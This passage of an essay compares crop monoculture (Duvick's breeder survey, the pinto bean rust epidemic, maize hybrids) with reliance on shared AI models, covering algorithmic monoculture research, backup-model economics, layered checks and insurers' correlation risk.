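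The study recommended that farmers grow more varieties of each crop, that breeders widen the genetic differences between varieties and within their breeding stock, and that the government do more to collect, store and describe seed from around the world. In 1981, Donald Duvick of Pioneer, who had dismissed the warnings from the Philippines in 1965, asked the leaders of 125 breeding programmes what had changed. He received 101 replies and published the results in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*.

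| Crop | Area under the six leading varieties, 1970 | Same measure, 1980 | Breeders who called vulnerability serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 68% | 38% | 7% |
| Soybean | 56% | 42% | 10% |
| Wheat | 41% | 38% | 25% |
| Maize (inbred lines) | 71% | 43% | 5% |

Across all the crops in the survey, 10% of breeders called vulnerability a serious problem, 44% had some concern and 46% thought it was not serious. The wheat breeders who called it serious all worked in public programmes. Duvick suggested that public breeders took a longer view, while private breeders, who had seed to sell, were judging from their own success in dealing with epidemics.

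Duvick argued that a count of varieties in the field misses four other kinds of diversity. Farmers replace their varieties every seven to nine years. Breeders hold thousands more in reserve, and had 7,642 maize hybrids in advanced trials in 1980. Breeders also hear about foreign diseases early enough to breed against them. Seed companies can move seed quickly. When heavy rain delayed planting in southern Ohio and Indiana in 1981, they sent in hybrids that would ripen before the frost.

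These are mostly ways of recovering from a failure, so they help less in countries with small breeding programmes. The National Research Council also questioned how much diversity had increased, because many maize hybrids with different names came from closely related parents. One comparison of the hybrids sold in 1981 and 1986 found no overall change in diversity, though five years is a short time.

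By 1993, breeders of some other crops still relied on a single source of sterile cytoplasm, as American maize breeders had before the epidemic of 1970. Sunflower hybrids throughout the world had one source, and hybrid rice in China's main growing areas, where hybrids covered 15 million hectares, had another. The council reported no epidemic resulting from either, but American maize with Texas cytoplasm also went without one for most of the 1960s.

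### The epidemic that somebody predicted

The 1972 study warned that edible dry beans depended on a "dangerously small germplasm base", meaning too narrow a range of breeding stock. M. W. Adams, who co-wrote it, then measured the danger by comparing bean varieties on 36 chemical and farming traits and combining their similarity with the area planted with each. In 1977 he found that pinto beans were at the greatest risk, especially in Colorado and Wyoming.

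Rust struck both states within five seasons. Growers in the region lost 25 to 50% of their yield in 1981 and 1982, and the damage in 1982 was $15–20 million. Most growers had kept planting susceptible varieties until the epidemic. Several years later, those varieties were still grown on 40% of the pinto bean land in Colorado and the neighbouring parts of Nebraska and Kansas.

This is one correct forecast, and nobody has counted how many similar forecasts were wrong. It still suggests that an assessor can sometimes identify a dangerous concentration without knowing exactly how it will fail. It also shows that a correct forecast may achieve little if the people who could act on it would have to give up a variety they like.

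### Are uniform varieties less reliable?

Brown used an experiment on maize to answer critics of modern farming, who often say that uniform varieties yield well in good years and collapse in bad ones. The experiment compared single-cross hybrids, which have two inbred parents and produce nearly identical plants, with double-cross hybrids, which have four inbred grandparents and produce plants that vary genetically. On average, single crosses did vary more in performance between years and places. But the best single crosses were as steady as the best double crosses and yielded more, and American farmers switched to them.

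This is good evidence that breeders can select a uniform variety that copes with ordinary changes in weather and soil. But we can infer little from it about how that variety would fare against a disease that was absent from the trials, as race T was from Hooker's early tests.

Brown also pointed out that East African maize was highly varied, but its plants shared a susceptibility, as American chestnuts did. A tropical rust spread through the maize in the early 1950s, and farmers recovered by bringing in resistant plants from the Caribbean and Mexico.

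### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times, although people usually assume it fails badly only when something unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking but gives both firms the same list.

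As a simplified example, suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are ordinary, and every ranking puts the outstanding candidate either first or last. A firm's own ranking puts them first 50% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 70% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 70% of the time, because a mistake in the algorithm's list affects them both. If they use their own independent rankings, which are weaker than the algorithm's, both miss the candidate only 25% of the time, so one of them succeeds 75% of the time.

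Each firm still does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 35% | 52.5% |
| Firm uses its own ranking | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Both firms therefore choose the algorithm and get 35% each, when they could have had 37.5%. They would do best as a pair if one used the algorithm and the other its own ranking, because together they would then find the candidate 85% of the time. But the firm using its own ranking could then gain 2.5 percentage points by switching to the algorithm, which would lower its rival's chance by 17.5 points. A farmer who plants the popular variety imposes the same kind of loss on others.

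In this example, both firms choose the algorithm and end up worse off only if its success rate is between about 67% and 75%. If it is less accurate, at least one firm prefers its own ranking, and if it is more accurate, sharing it is better than having two separate rankings.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm would have this effect. The proof assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice is on average better than its second. It also assumes that the firm choosing second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

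### The defence of a shared algorithm

Manish Raghavan later defended algorithmic monoculture in a paper with Hedden. They consider the objections that monoculture excludes people unfairly, that it gives people too little control or too much opportunity to game the system, and that it wastes information. They find the first two objections weak and the third more serious but often fixable.

They argue that a shared ranking does not exclude more people from work, because the number of jobs stays the same. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, though sharing one changes which ten. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, many more applicants got no interview when all the firms used one model, but an extra interview matters much less if it does not lead to an extra job.

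On information, they point out that one algorithm can combine many others. In the example above, a shared list could rank the algorithm's first choice first and one firm's own first choice second. Two firms hiring from that list would find the outstanding candidate 85% of the time, as often as they would with the best mixture of separate rankings. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a combined ranking led to slightly better hires than separate rankings did, and both did better than an ordinary shared ranking.

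Hedden and Raghavan accept that diversity helps people discover good options. Suppose everyone follows one restaurant guide, which always recommends the restaurant with the best results so far. If the best restaurant has a few bad nights early on, the guide stops recommending it and gets no new results that would correct the mistake. Several guides that don't share results are less likely to all drop that restaurant. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely than a single group to produce the evidence that identifies the better of two options. Real platforms reduce this problem by deliberately trying out less certain options, and some users ignore the recommendations anyway.

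The paper acknowledges that combining many algorithms may be impractical because somebody has to build and run them all. Its simulations also assume that the separate rankings have independent errors, but the errors of real AI models are not independent.

### Which results apply to agents that act?

The answer on exclusion applies to selection for a fixed number of places. Once one firm hires the top candidate, the next has to look further down the list, so even firms with identical rankings make different choices. But when 10,000 copies of a model check invoices, one copy approving a forged invoice doesn't stop the others from approving more. Hedden and Raghavan expect their conclusions to extend to lending and college admissions, but leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

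The two-firm result also depends on competition for something scarce. It could apply to shopping agents looking for the same underpriced flat, but not to agents that summarise separate documents.

The results on combining and exploring have wider uses. A firm could ask several models to judge a payment before an agent makes it. Combining models at every step of a long task would be expensive, so most firms would probably do it only for actions that are hard to undo. Research agents that all pursue the idea that looks most promising could miss a better one, as happens with the restaurant guide.

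The paper hardly tests the danger of sudden, shared failure seen in crop epidemics. Its introduction mentions total crop failure, but its models include no attackers, outages or new diseases. A combined algorithm might be very accurate in normal times and still go wrong for all its users on the same day. The paper weakens the case against monoculture in ordinary hiring, but it leaves open how much harm such a failure would do.

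### When agents need to make different choices

Sometimes identical agents do badly simply because they behave alike. Suppose two delivery agents must each choose one of two loading bays, and both lose time if they pick the same one. If they start identical and learn in the same way from the same experience, they never come to prefer different bays. The best they can do while remaining identical is to choose at random, and they still pick the same bay half the time.

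*The Symmetry Trap* (Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues) proves that agents with identical starting points get stuck in this way in a class of games that reward different choices. The agents stay stuck unless the differences between them exceed a threshold. Experiments gave matching results with small learning programs, with language models in a repeated contest over whether to fight or give way, and with simulated firms deciding how much to produce.

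Collisions become more likely as the number of agents grows. If N agents choose at random among N places, the chance that a particular agent collides with another is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^(N−1). This chance is 50% for two agents and 61% for ten, and *Position* (2026) shows that it approaches about 63% in very large groups.

Developers can often fix this problem easily, without buying a second model, by numbering the agents and telling each one which place to use. *Position* accepts that this works while conditions stay the same, but notes that fixed roles go out of date when the best assignment depends on something no single agent can see. The agents then need a signal from somebody with a wider view.

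Identical behaviour can also be useful. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives reasons to expect AI agents to excel when they all need to choose the same action. For instance, drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, and agents that exchange data need a common format. A firm should therefore decide which differences it needs before paying for diversity.

### How much is a backup worth?

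Suppose a firm's main model has a probability q of a serious failure in a given year, and that such a failure would cost the firm an amount L. A second model has the same probability of failing, and the two failures have a correlation r. If the second model is ready to take over, it saves the firm an average each year of

q × (1 − q) × (1 − r) × L

If each model has a 5% chance of failure and the firm loses $10 million only when both fail, a backup model reduces the expected loss by $475,000 when failures are independent. The reduction falls to $285,000 if the correlation between their failures, r, is 0.4, and to $47,500 if r is 0.9. A firm that cares only about its average costs should pay for the backup if it costs less than this reduction.

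The correlation estimates of about 0.4 for models from different companies come from test questions. The correlation may be higher for a new attack and lower for an outage, so a firm would need a separate estimate for each kind of failure.

The formula also counts only the firm's own loss. If each failure costs customers and others another $30 million, the same backup prevents an average of $1.14 million of harm a year when r is 0.4. A firm would reject a backup that cost $500,000, even though it would be well worth the money for society. The gap between the backup's value to the firm and its value to society grows if many firms fail together, because customers then can't switch to another firm.

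### Crop remedies applied to AI

| Crop remedy | Equivalent for AI agents | Main cost | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of varieties | Different base models sharing the same work | Testing and maintaining each model, and giving some work to weaker ones | A weakness specific to one model |
| Seed banks and reserve varieties | A tested second model, an older version or trained staff | Keeping the reserve ready | An outage, a withdrawal or a bad update |
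| Records of the area planted | A record of which base model does each job | Getting the information from suppliers | Hidden dependence on one model |
| Stacked resistance genes | Several different checks on each action | Delays and false alarms | An input that fools the main model |

A mixture of models limits how much of the work fails at once only if its members have different weaknesses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines what a developer gives up to get those differences from a single set of training data. Some errors depend on random choices made during training. If such an error has an independent 10% chance of appearing in each training run, the chance that three models trained from different random starts all have it is 0.1%.

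Other errors come from the data. Suppose one case in 1,000 is of a rare type and the training set has 1,000 cases. There is a 37% chance that the set contains no example of the rare type, and new random starts cannot supply one. With 5,000 cases, the chance falls to 0.7%. The theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, so these figures don't apply directly to language models. But they suggest that a firm should find out why a model fails before paying to train several versions of it.

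Keeping a second AI model in reserve usually sacrifices less performance than running a permanent mixture, because the best model can still do nearly all the work. But a reserve of models, like a reserve of seeds, can lose much of its value if nobody tests it. By 1982 American seed banks held more than 400,000 samples, but Brown reported that breeders used few of them because most had never been tested for useful traits. Duvick blamed "national stinginess" for this neglect.

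Keeping records costs less than maintaining diversity, but it can stop when people become less worried about epidemics. The National Research Council complained that the US Department of Agriculture had stopped tracking which varieties farmers planted, so nobody could repeat the 1972 assessment. Seed companies kept their own sales figures private. AI suppliers similarly know which customers use which models. A regulator could ask for this information without requiring anyone to change supplier, although the pinto bean epidemic suggests that information alone may not be enough.

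Stacking defences works when an attacker must defeat them all at once. Rice breeders in Asia instead released genes for resistance to an insect, the brown planthopper, one at a time. The varieties IR26, IR36 and IR56 each carried a different gene, and new forms of the insect soon overcame them. An AI developer who blocks each new attack as it appears may give attackers the same chance to adapt.

The layers also need to be different. If an agent and an independent checker each miss 5% of frauds, only 0.25% of frauds get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.4, about 2.2% do, almost nine times as many. A fixed limit on payments is a cruder check, but it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so a message that fools the agent cannot get a larger payment through. Of the four remedies, combining different layers is probably the best first step for a firm whose agents can move money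 or delete files, because it doesn't need a second model as good as the first.

### Why insurers care about shared models

An insurer has a direct interest in whether its customers fail together. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it pays about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $25 million. If one shared cause accounts for all the risk, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

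In a joint study presented in *AI Resilience* (University of St.Gallen, 2026), the university and Zurich Insurance Group warn of failures spreading across whole industries. Business Quarter explains that the study separates concentration risk, which comes from relying on the same supplier or service, from correlation risk, which comes from different systems making similar mistakes. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, stresses that correlation risk can spread losses even among customers with different providers.

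The study rests on expert opinion, and 36 of its 50 interviews were with Zurich's own executives. But insurers do have a problem, because they normally set prices from past claims, and a rare shared failure may not appear in those records until it happens. Asia Insurance Review reports that the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance firm Armilla found loss histories and other standard tools unreliable for AI risks that affect many customers at once.

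Insurance could still make firms pay for some of the risk they create for others. An insurer could ask which base model each important agent uses, then charge a new customer more if many of its existing customers already rely on the same model. The insurer would need accurate answers, and firms that rely on their suppliers' assurances may be unable to give them.
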